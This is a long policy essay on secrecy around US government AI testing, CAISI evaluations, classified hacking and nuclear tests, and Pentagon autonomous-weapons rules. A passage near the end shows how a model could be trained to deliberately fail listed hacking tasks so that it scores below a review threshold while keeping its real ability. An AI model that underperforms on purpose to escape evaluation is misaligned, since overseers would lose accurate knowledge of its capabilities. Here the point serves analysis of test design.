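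The reasons for classifying the benchmarks do not seem to apply to the rest of the framework. It may contain rules on which office a developer should contact, how long officials have to reply, what qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner, and how a developer can object to a designation. An adversary would gain almost nothing from knowing these rules. The exclusion of open models, now widely reported, also gives foreign hackers no evident help. The government could reply that publishing the rules would make them harder to revise while the process is new. An agency can still publish a first version and revise it later, although each change would then draw public attention.

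### The dispute over fairness

The Next Web calls the combination of secret benchmarks, secret thresholds and a 30-day preview a de facto barrier that companies "cannot publicly evaluate or challenge". A company inside the process can still complain to officials in private, and if they share its assessment, it may be able to show that a test was badly designed. But its staff must have clearances and a need to know before they can read a classified assessment. Large companies that already work for the military probably have such people, and a start-up probably does not.

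A developer can also decline to take part, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this freedom exists in name only. In Yicai's report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly describes the process as "soft compliance" that a company could not really refuse once the White House considered its model a national security risk. The June directive gives this argument some support, but it is only one case, and the Commerce Department acted before the framework existed. No company is publicly known to have suffered for declining a review under the framework.

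Researchers outside the companies have less information. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects that the public cannot judge the quality of the benchmarks or know which organisations are shaping the framework. Officials also reduced the other evidence available to outsiders by telling CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

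The claim that secrecy favours large companies is plausible but unproven. The companies that commented on the draft could argue for terms that suited them, and a company that knows the rules can plan its training and release dates around them. Semafor points out that an unbriefed company would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. But the burden of review falls mainly on the largest developers, and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. A maker of open models may gain from being exempt. The clearest loser would be a smaller company with a closed model approaching the frontier, which might be covered but was not consulted on the draft. In its fact sheet on the order, the White House denied being in the business of "picking winners and losers".

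Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. They included the conservative Americans for Prosperity, the free-market R Street Institute, and two groups on the left, Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but says the government has a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories warn that sharing the text only with the largest companies could help those companies capture their regulator, and that Congress needs to read it before writing its own rules. Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House for its criteria.

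The concession makes the letter hard to dismiss, because a government with good reasons to hide the benchmarks could still grant most of the request. The word "standards" is a weak point because the signatories do not explain whether they want the threshold itself, which officials would resist most strongly, or only the general criteria for deciding which models are covered.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the campaign with the Center for Democracy and Technology, had compared the framework in August to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison supports a partial release better than a full one, since American bank regulators publish their rules but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. The group also overstated its case in its press release on the letter by calling the framework the only federal check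 on models before deployment. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before its launch in June, and the Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements gave federal testers access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Those agreements did not cover every leading developer or require public reporting of the tests.

The White House did not publish the framework in response. It was still unreleased on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, according to Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*. There appears to be no report of a release by early December. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. Under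 the order's sequence, the institute might have to wait until American officials have had their 30 days, and might then get access only if those officials and the developer accept it as a trusted partner. The British government did not respond when Axios asked about the framework in August.

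## Government tests of AI models whose results stay unpublished

When the White House finished its framework, federal agencies had been testing AI models under voluntary agreements for about two years. In most cases the public knows little more than that the tests took place. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads the unclassified testing. By October 2026 CAISI had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), but nearly all the documents about its testing use the old name.

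### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models in the June export dispute, have a more extensive public record than most models. That record starts in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

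The three companies in that title signed similar agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these allow tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified environments. The announcement does not state whether CAISI may publish its results or whether a developer may block publication. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements from its website the same month, without explanation.

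The developer then supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals of dangerous requests would obscure some of the abilities testers want to measure. This makes the results harder for outsiders to check. If CAISI published a score, a university researcher with an ordinary account could not fully reproduce it, because they would be testing a more restricted version of the model.

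Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have run its own test in the June case, days before Anthropic disabled the two models. The test's contents are not public, but NSM-25 gives a rough idea of its likely scope. In it, Biden told CAISI's predecessor to look for the ability to aid cyberattacks, to speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, to act maliciously without human direction, and to build other models that can do these things.

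The results go to the developer and to other agencies. NIST says members of the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government, regularly give feedback and may take part in the tests. In the June case, Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

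Almost none of this reached the public. Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer found that the card lists multiple vulnerabilities discovered by Britain's AISI but none discovered by CAISI. Readers can't tell from the card whether CAISI found nothing new, Anthropic left out its findings, or the findings were too sensitive to publish.

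Classification probably explains only a small share of the unpublished results. It would cover any tests that CAISI ran in a classified environment, but much of CAISI's work is unclassified. Confidentiality explains more, since developers have good reason to protect the details of an unreleased model. That reason weakens once the model is on sale, and CAISI could then publish the model's scores without revealing how it works. If CAISI still publishes nothing, the most likely reason is that officials chose not to.

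### Who decides what CAISI publishes

The most important decision to keep results unpublished, the June pause in public reports, seems to have come from above CAISI. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who ordered it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Gizmodo. The order came amid worries that advanced models could be misused for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing and share its findings inside the government.

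Those worries justify withholding some results. For example, a terrorist could learn which model to use from a report that a certain model gives unusually good advice on growing a pathogen. But the same worries are a poor reason to withhold a report that a model did badly, or a description of how CAISI tests models.

CAISI's independence has since become more doubtful. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House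 office.

The White House cited coordination problems as a reason for the move. Closer ties could help, since CAISI's findings in June seem to have had little effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. But the same officials would then supervise the testers, use their results to shape policy, and decide what the public learns about the tests. A tester who thinks a policy rests on a misreading of the results would have to tell the people who made the policy.

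Members of both parties have objected to the results staying unpublished. Republican senator Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argues that published findings help other researchers and the companies that build benchmarks. He also praises the NSA's expertise and wants it to work with CAISI, so his request is compatible with keeping some tests classified.

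### More than 40 evaluations and few reports

NIST announced on May 5, 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. No later total appears to be public. NIST did not break the figure down by company or type of risk. It also does not define an evaluation, so a single one could be a month of testing for biological weapons risks or a quick repeat of an old hacking test on a slightly newer model.

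In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the British institute released a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. A voluntary agreement with an American developer therefore does not rule out publication.

Since then, CAISI's detailed public evaluations have mostly concerned Chinese models. It has published at least four since September 2025, including two on DeepSeek's models and two on Moonshot AI's Kimi models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) is a good example of how much a testing body can disclose. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results had put it about two months behind.

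The table gives some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model and GPT-5.5 an OpenAI one.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Translating software between languages (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Science (FrontierScience) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
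| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI also explained that it combined the scores using a statistical method from educational testing, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together, gave each of the five fields equal weight, and compared DeepSeek's ability with those of earlier American models.

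An outsider can dispute the finding that DeepSeek's model is "eight months behind". The method gives each model a single ability score across all fields, but DeepSeek's model slightly beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and was far behind it in hacking. The eight-month figure therefore averages near equality in some fields with a long lag in others. The hacking result also comes from only one benchmark, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a subset of the tasks, as it disclosed in a note under the table.

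CAISI can answer some of these objections. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. Outsiders must take the PortBench result on trust because that benchmark is not public, but they can rerun most of the others. Critics can debate these details because CAISI published its methods along with its conclusion. If it had published only the conclusion, they could do little more than point out that DeepSeek disagreed.

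There are innocent reasons for the difference in treatment. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open model, so CAISI could download it without promising its developer anything. American developers lend their unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the government embarrassed them. A public warning can also matter more for a Chinese open model, because American businesses may adopt the model without any other official advice on its security. Budd makes this last point about CAISI's earlier findings on DeepSeek.

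But the reports also suit the government's commercial interest in showing that American models are better, and they leave the public with the least official information about the most capable models. CAISI tests those models too, and the DeepSeek report includes scores for some of them, but only for comparison and without any discussion of the American models' weaknesses.

Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. In an earlier report, on Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST measured political censorship and reported that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings, although its instructions in Trump's AI Action Plan were to publish them "as appropriate". Fear of helping hackers or terrorists can't explain this omission.

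### What Britain's institute adds

The June pause did not stop all publication. On July 23, about six weeks later, CAISI and AISI released a joint report on the hacking ability of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. No official appears to have explained the exception. Perhaps the pause applied mainly to American models, or the British institute's involvement made a difference. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

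NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

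The second test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They also listed the ways the simulation was easier than a real attack, such as having no human defenders.

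The written findings mostly treat the best American models as an unnamed group, which reached step 28.5 on average. CAISI had switched off their safeguards for the test. Leaving out the names might make it slightly harder for a criminal to choose a model, but a criminal with an ordinary account would face the safeguards anyway. The omission also protects the developers from unflattering comparisons. The names would be among the most useful facts in the report for a customer deciding which model to allow on a company network.

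AISI's findings on American models also reach the public through the developers' own documents. Like Anthropic's system card for Fable and Mythos, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. These cards are much less informative than a report like the one on Kimi K3, because the developer decides how to describe a flaw and how much of the test to explain. But they do connect a finding to a specific model, so an outsider can ask the developer whether it fixed the flaw.

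Transformer takes the cards as evidence that AISI is better at this work. That may be true, since AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But CAISI may have reported its best findings privately, so the cards are an uncertain guide to its ability. Secrecy could also hurt CAISI, because Congress is considering how much money and authority to give it, and members who cannot see its unpublished work may conclude that it has done little.

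### Classified hacking tests

Under Biden's NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, led voluntary unclassified tests of AI models, except on nuclear risks, which the Energy Department handled. Other agencies were to develop classified tests in their own fields. They were to share results with the institute within 30 days of completing an evaluation, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. These provisions did not cover tests of whether an agency should use a model for its own national security work.

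Biden gave the NSA 120 days to develop fast, systematic classified tests of how much a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Trump later expanded the agency's role through the classified benchmarks and secret threshold in Executive Order 14409.

Classified hacking tests may be better than public ones. The NSA could, for example, use flaws that no one else knows about, so a developer could not have trained its model on them. But outsiders can partly check the results because good public benchmarks of hacking ability exist. If the NSA rated a model harmless and the model did very well on ExploitBench, independent researchers would have reason to doubt the agency's test. They would not know which test was wrong, but they could publish their scores and press for an explanation.

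### Why nuclear tests are a special case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the separate statute on nuclear weapons information, treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "restricted data" as soon as it is created, without any decision by an official.

Under this rule, a model's correct and detailed answer to a question about weapon design might itself be restricted data, although no cleared person had written it. A company that tested a model with such questions on its own computers could create a secret that it was not allowed to keep there. Its staff also could not grade the answers properly, since that requires knowing the correct ones.

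Biden's solution was to test companies' models where the classified information was kept. He told the Energy Department to seek facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, and to find technical and legal ways to move the models there quickly and securely. The department was to act mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It had 180 days to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, which was to take no more than 30 days from the model's arrival. Testers were to try the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might improve its performance.

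A developer may learn only a summary of the results. For example, testers might tell a company that its model answered three of 50 questions correctly. They couldn't say which three without confirming that those answers are true, which would reveal weapons information. The company couldn't tell whether its model had learned something dangerous or made three lucky guesses. It might make the model refuse questions about a whole area of physics, which would also inconvenience students and reactor engineers.

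Outside critics have a harder time checking tests of a model's nuclear knowledge than tests of its hacking ability. They can ask a public model about nuclear physics, but without a clearance they cannot reliably grade an answer about weapon design. The secrecy is well justified, because a published answer key would be a guide to building a weapon. But it also means that a badly written test could stay in use for years unless an insider noticed.

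Some facts about these tests would be safe to publish. Biden ordered the Energy Department to send him an assessment at least once a year with a short summary of each nuclear evaluation, a recommendation on whether to correct anything, and a statement on whether the methods were adequate. CAISI's predecessor had to send him a similar report on its own tests. Admitting that the methods were weak would help outside critics a great deal and need not reveal any weapon design.

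The memorandum did not require either body to publish its report. The first reports were due in July 2025, and neither body appears to have said publicly whether it wrote one. The duty to report ended when Trump rescinded NSM-25, but the Atomic Energy Act still applies to any nuclear-related test of AI models that agencies run.

Chemistry and biology have no equivalent of the nuclear rule, so officials can choose how much to classify. Biden wanted a plan for classified tests in both fields, with safeguards to ensure that nobody mistook the tests for the development of offensive weapons. Secrecy makes that mistake more likely, because a foreign government that learns of a hidden American project on AI and pathogens may assume it is for weapons development.

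DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026, was more open. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISI, which had chosen the subject. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran it on about 30 leading models and told FedScoop that they were generally right about half the time, while the best scored roughly 67 percent. The models answered most of the questions that they identified as having a possible harmful use.

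Scale withheld the questions, so outsiders can't check individual ones. But they know the test's subject, size and general result, and they can argue about whether models should answer fewer such questions. Scale had a commercial reason to publicise its work, because it sells testing services and hopes to build more benchmarks for the government.

### What an outsider can conclude from "the government tested it"

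The statement gives no methods, scores or thresholds, so it shows only that officials had some access to the model and ran at least one test. They may not have approved the model or had the power to stop its release. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Ars Technica reported similar doubts when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Critics quoted in *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) warned that voluntary tests might offer only "performative reassurances".

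An accurate short summary can also mislead. Officials could have accurately said that Kimi K3 completed a full attack on the simulated network, that it failed in nine attempts out of ten, or that it got about halfway on average. The first statement sounds alarming and the second reassuring. A reader needs the number of attempts and the average to see that the statements describe the same result.

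A finding that "the model could not complete the attack" means little unless the tester discloses how many times the model tried. If a model's true chance of completing the attack is one in ten, a tester who tries once has a 90 percent chance of seeing it fail, and a tester who tries ten times still has about a 35 percent chance of seeing no success. Even one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of the true rate, since it is consistent with rates from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

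A critic would also need to know which version of the model the government tested, whether its safeguards were on, and what the developer changed afterwards. None of these facts would reveal the test questions, and CAISI disclosed most of them in its reports on Chinese models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an article on strengthening Executive Order 14409, argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith". The same standard could reasonably apply to the government's tests of those AI systems.

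When a company releases an American model after a government test and CAISI publishes nothing, an outsider should be about as worried as before. Silence would suggest that the test found no serious problem if CAISI had a known rule of publishing such problems. But it has announced no such rule, and officials told it to pause its reports whatever the results were.

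## Secrecy in military AI planning

The defence department publishes its general rules on AI, including its current AI strategy and its 2023 rules for weapons that choose their own targets. It keeps most of the decisions it makes under these rules secret. Outsiders generally cannot find out which projects are classified, how commanders would use AI in a particular war, or which weapons have passed review.

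### The strategy and its classified annex

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy in January as a six-page memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and started seven projects to lead that change. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to leading American AI models.

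Hegseth sent a classified annex separately and referred to others. The public text discloses only that the annexes contain "special initiatives", which the department will also speed up. The chief digital and AI office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI, is to rank these initiatives alongside other projects by speed and impact. Outsiders know how officials will judge the secret projects, but not what the projects are. They can still object that ranking projects by speed rewards teams for cutting tests short.

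Even some of the public descriptions are uninformative. Project Grant, for example, is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That could mean software that predicts an opponent's reactions, a new pattern of military exercises, or something else.

Operational plans, which set out how commanders would fight a particular opponent, are even more secret. The public may learn about AI's part in them only once the fighting has started, when it is too late for outsiders to question the plan. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* relays reports that Anthropic's Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran.

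The department also withholds planning documents that seem to contain few military secrets. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of November 30 about a planned headquarters for the military's drones and robots. Officials want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. They wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent notes that such a command must be authorised by statute. A lawyer could usefully dispute how far delegation can go, without revealing anything about the drones to an enemy.

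### Which autonomous weapons have approval

The Department of Defense's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Officials cleared the latest publicly known version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), for public release. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

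According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), weapons that the directive covers need a senior review on top of the ordinary one. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development starts. Before the military fields it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

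The department does not disclose how it applies these rules. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed a lethal autonomous weapon. Congress, however, receives notice of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, a yearly report on approvals and deployments.

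Critics can still use the directive's public text to check what officials say about it. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can meet this standard by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. The official may have meant "in the loop" loosely, but if the directive were secret, outsiders would have only the official's version.

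Outsiders can also see what the directive leaves out. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software such as Agent Network might escape the senior review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Outsiders can join this debate without secret information, but only insiders know how the department classifies the software it already uses.

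### What NSPM-11 ordered

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the military and intelligence agencies several tasks, and the White House text treats publication differently in each case.

| Task | Due in 2026 | Instructions on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 | September 3 | None |
| Write a joint strategy for managing AI risk | October 3 | Publication follows White House review |
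| Write standard methods for testing AI systems | October 3 | Publication "where appropriate" |

As of early December, there appears to be no public report that officials completed any of these tasks or missed a deadline. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that the update to the directive is late or unpublished, because journalists, senators and arms-control groups were waiting for it and the department released the 2023 version. By law, the secretary must also tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so if the department met the deadline, the committees should have known by early October.

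People argued about the update in June without knowing what would be in it, since there was no published draft to check their views against. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks to American and allied troops if a rapid revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. About a week later, NOTUS reported that he had received no reply. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and he suggested elsewhere that a new version could be easier for the public to understand.

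A public dispute led to NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, as Nguyen recounts. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the department's actions unprecedented.

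The rule applies to companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the policy. Trump did not define a pattern or say how many incidents make one, so a company that refuses one military use of its model and later another can't tell whether the rule applies to it.

Agency heads can grant waivers, for example to support an operation or to share intelligence on threats. The public would probably hear about a major termination, because the company has reason to complain, but is less likely to hear about a waiver, which suits both sides. The department could therefore denounce a company's model as unacceptable while still relying on it under a waiver, and critics would not know that the department's conduct undercut its argument.

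Some secrecy about these waivers is reasonable. An enemy who learned that an operation depended on one company's model would know which company to attack. But a yearly count of waivers would not reveal that. Congress already has a right to be notified when the department waives a weapons review, but under NSPM-11, notices of contract waivers go only to the White House.

The testing provisions may matter most to technical critics. The NSA director, acting for the secretary of war, and the director of national intelligence must send their testing methods to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director before any publication. Both White House officials have also gained influence over CAISI. Trump attached the words "where appropriate" to the testing methods but not to the risk strategy, so outsiders have firmer grounds to expect the strategy to be published.

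Nguyen points out that NSPM-11 moves testing from a civilian body to the national security agencies. This has advantages, because military testers know the conditions in which soldiers will use a system. But fewer people outside the military will see how the tests work unless officials publish the methods.

### Second opinions inside the department

A secret plan can still receive good criticism if someone inside the department has access to it, the skill to assess it and the freedom to disagree. The obvious candidate is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions rather than whether they meet contract specifications.

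The test director belongs to a working group that advises the senior reviewers of autonomous weapons. The group also includes representatives of the under secretaries, the department's top lawyer, the CDAO and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The test director's approval is not required. If he warned that a drone often confused ambulances with military trucks, the approving officials could overrule him, and the public would probably never find out.

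The under secretary for research and engineering has conflicting roles. This official approves autonomous weapons before development and, since August 2025, has supervised the CDAO, which is responsible for the safe use of AI. Under Hegseth's strategy, the under secretary also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. Hegseth wants to remove obstacles in several areas, including test and evaluation.

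The review of autonomous weapons comes from a directive, so on a literal reading the board could waive it. But the directive gives the deputy secretary the power to waive the review, and the public text of the strategy does not resolve the conflict. It is also unclear whether Congress would be notified of a waiver by the board, since the law requires notice of waivers issued under the directive.

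The CDAO's responsible AI division is very small. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, or 126 for each member of the division. Other parts of the department do most of the responsible AI work, so the division does not have to examine every project itself, but it has little capacity to question them.

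The auditors also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their projects in real operations, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The department agreed to address the staff shortage but had not done so by late October.

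Congress has ordered another internal body, a steering committee on advanced AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027 on matters including how the department should evaluate advanced AI and limit its risks. Its chairs are the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who already decide on waivers and approvals for autonomous weapons. They will know the programs well but will be reviewing a policy they help run.

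### The military case for secrecy

An opponent who knows a weapon's limits can exploit them. Suppose a drone correctly recognises 95 of 100 trucks in the open, but only 40 of 100 under a cheap sheet that blocks heat. An army that learned this could buy thousands of sheets within weeks. Every drone with the same software would have the same weakness until its makers had collected new images, retrained the model and tested it again.

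The argument for secrecy is especially strong for test results. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An honest test report would list the countermeasures that worked, which an opponent would want to know. Even an average score could help an opponent decide how many decoys to build.

Secrecy gives less protection once a weapon is in wide use, because an opponent can capture one or watch it fail. It also creates problems for the military. Pentagon leaders complained in an October 2026 memo that outdated classification procedures cause "dysfunction" and endanger the department's mission, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). They plan to test using AI to manage the process.

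### Assumptions that could be debated openly

A military plan also depends on general assumptions about reliability, speed and the opponent's progress. Officials could often open these assumptions to criticism without revealing how to defeat a particular weapon.

Reliability is the most technical of the three. Suppose planners send five drones at a target, each with a 60 percent chance of recognising it, and need only one to succeed. If the drones fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. But drones that run the same model may all fail for the same reason, such as an unfamiliar type of camouflage. In the extreme case, they always succeed or fail together, and the chance that all five fail is 40 percent.

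A statistician could ask whether the department treats such failures as independent, and officials could answer without disclosing the 60 percent figure or the type of camouflage. Officials could also publish general rules on how often staff must recheck the data behind a target, since an enemy would learn very little from a rule against relying on old records. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

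The department has already published its main assumption about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not behave as their users intend. He gave no evidence for this comparison and applied it to the whole department. It may well hold for a program that drafts supply orders, where staff can correct a mistake the next day, but it is much less convincing for software that recommends targets. The department could publish a separate judgement for each broad type of use and let outsiders dispute it.

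Two public documents also appear to conflict in practice. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a change, such as one caused by machine learning, alters how a weapon operates. If a new model alters a weapon in this way, the department has to finish the tests within those 30 days, shorten them, or miss the target. Officials could say how long a proper test usually takes without disclosing results.

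Estimates of an opponent's progress are harder to share. For decades, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment specialized in long-term comparisons of American and foreign military power, and much of its work was classified. An estimate of how well a foreign army uses AI may depend on a spy or an intercepted message, so publishing the details could expose the source.

Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race in which the United States is ahead, but it doesn't estimate the size of the lead. The size matters a great deal to the argument for speed, because with a one-year lead the military could test a new system for three months and stay ahead, while with a two-month lead it could not. Officials could publish a range for the lead, along with the kind of evidence that would change their minds. CAISI's public estimate that DeepSeek's model was eight months behind the best American ones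 is a starting point, although an army with a weaker model could still field it sooner.

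## What secrecy protects and how it affects judgment

Officials who keep an AI plan secret usually have an opponent in mind, often with good reason. The harm secrecy does is harder to see, because it consists largely of mistakes that nobody noticed. Most writing on this trade-off is about wars and spying, but much of it applies to AI with little change.

### The case for secrecy

What the US government knows about foreign AI often depends on a source, such as a tapped data link or an official who passes on documents. If the foreign government learns what the Americans know, it may work out how they found out and shut off the source, leaving analysts without it for every later estimate.

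A rival can also copy or evade a plan. AI research is expensive partly because many approaches fail, so a list of the methods a military laboratory had tried and dropped would save a rival time even without technical details. A rival that knew which signs American analysts look for when searching for hidden data centres could disguise those signs.

Pozen explains in *Deep Secrecy* (Stanford Law Review, 2010) that small disclosures can add up. An analyst might combine a budget line, a job advertisement and a change in a supplier's delivery dates into a picture that none of them gives alone. Officials can use this argument to hide even the outline of a program. Pozen objects that the argument has no limiting principle, since almost any fact might be part of some picture. Hiding the pieces also stops citizens and allies from assembling them into useful criticism.

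Tests need secrecy for a different reason. A developer that hopes to avoid a review wants its model to score low. Suppose a model can complete 70 of 100 hacking tasks and a score of 60 triggers a review. A developer with the list of tasks could train the model to fail 15 of those it can complete. The model would then score 55 and escape review, but it would still complete about 70 percent of similar tasks not on the list. Only tasks still in use need to be secret for this reason. Officials could publish retired tasks so that outsiders could judge whether the test had measured the right thing.

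Secrecy can also improve advice. The British government used this argument when it refused to release the minutes of Cabinet meetings about military action in Iraq. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, quotes the attorney general's reason that ministers "must have the confidence to challenge each other in private". An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, similarly argues that advisers are more likely to tell people in power unwelcome truths if they can do so privately. An official with doubts about a minister's favourite AI project may well keep them to herself if she expects them to appear in a newspaper.

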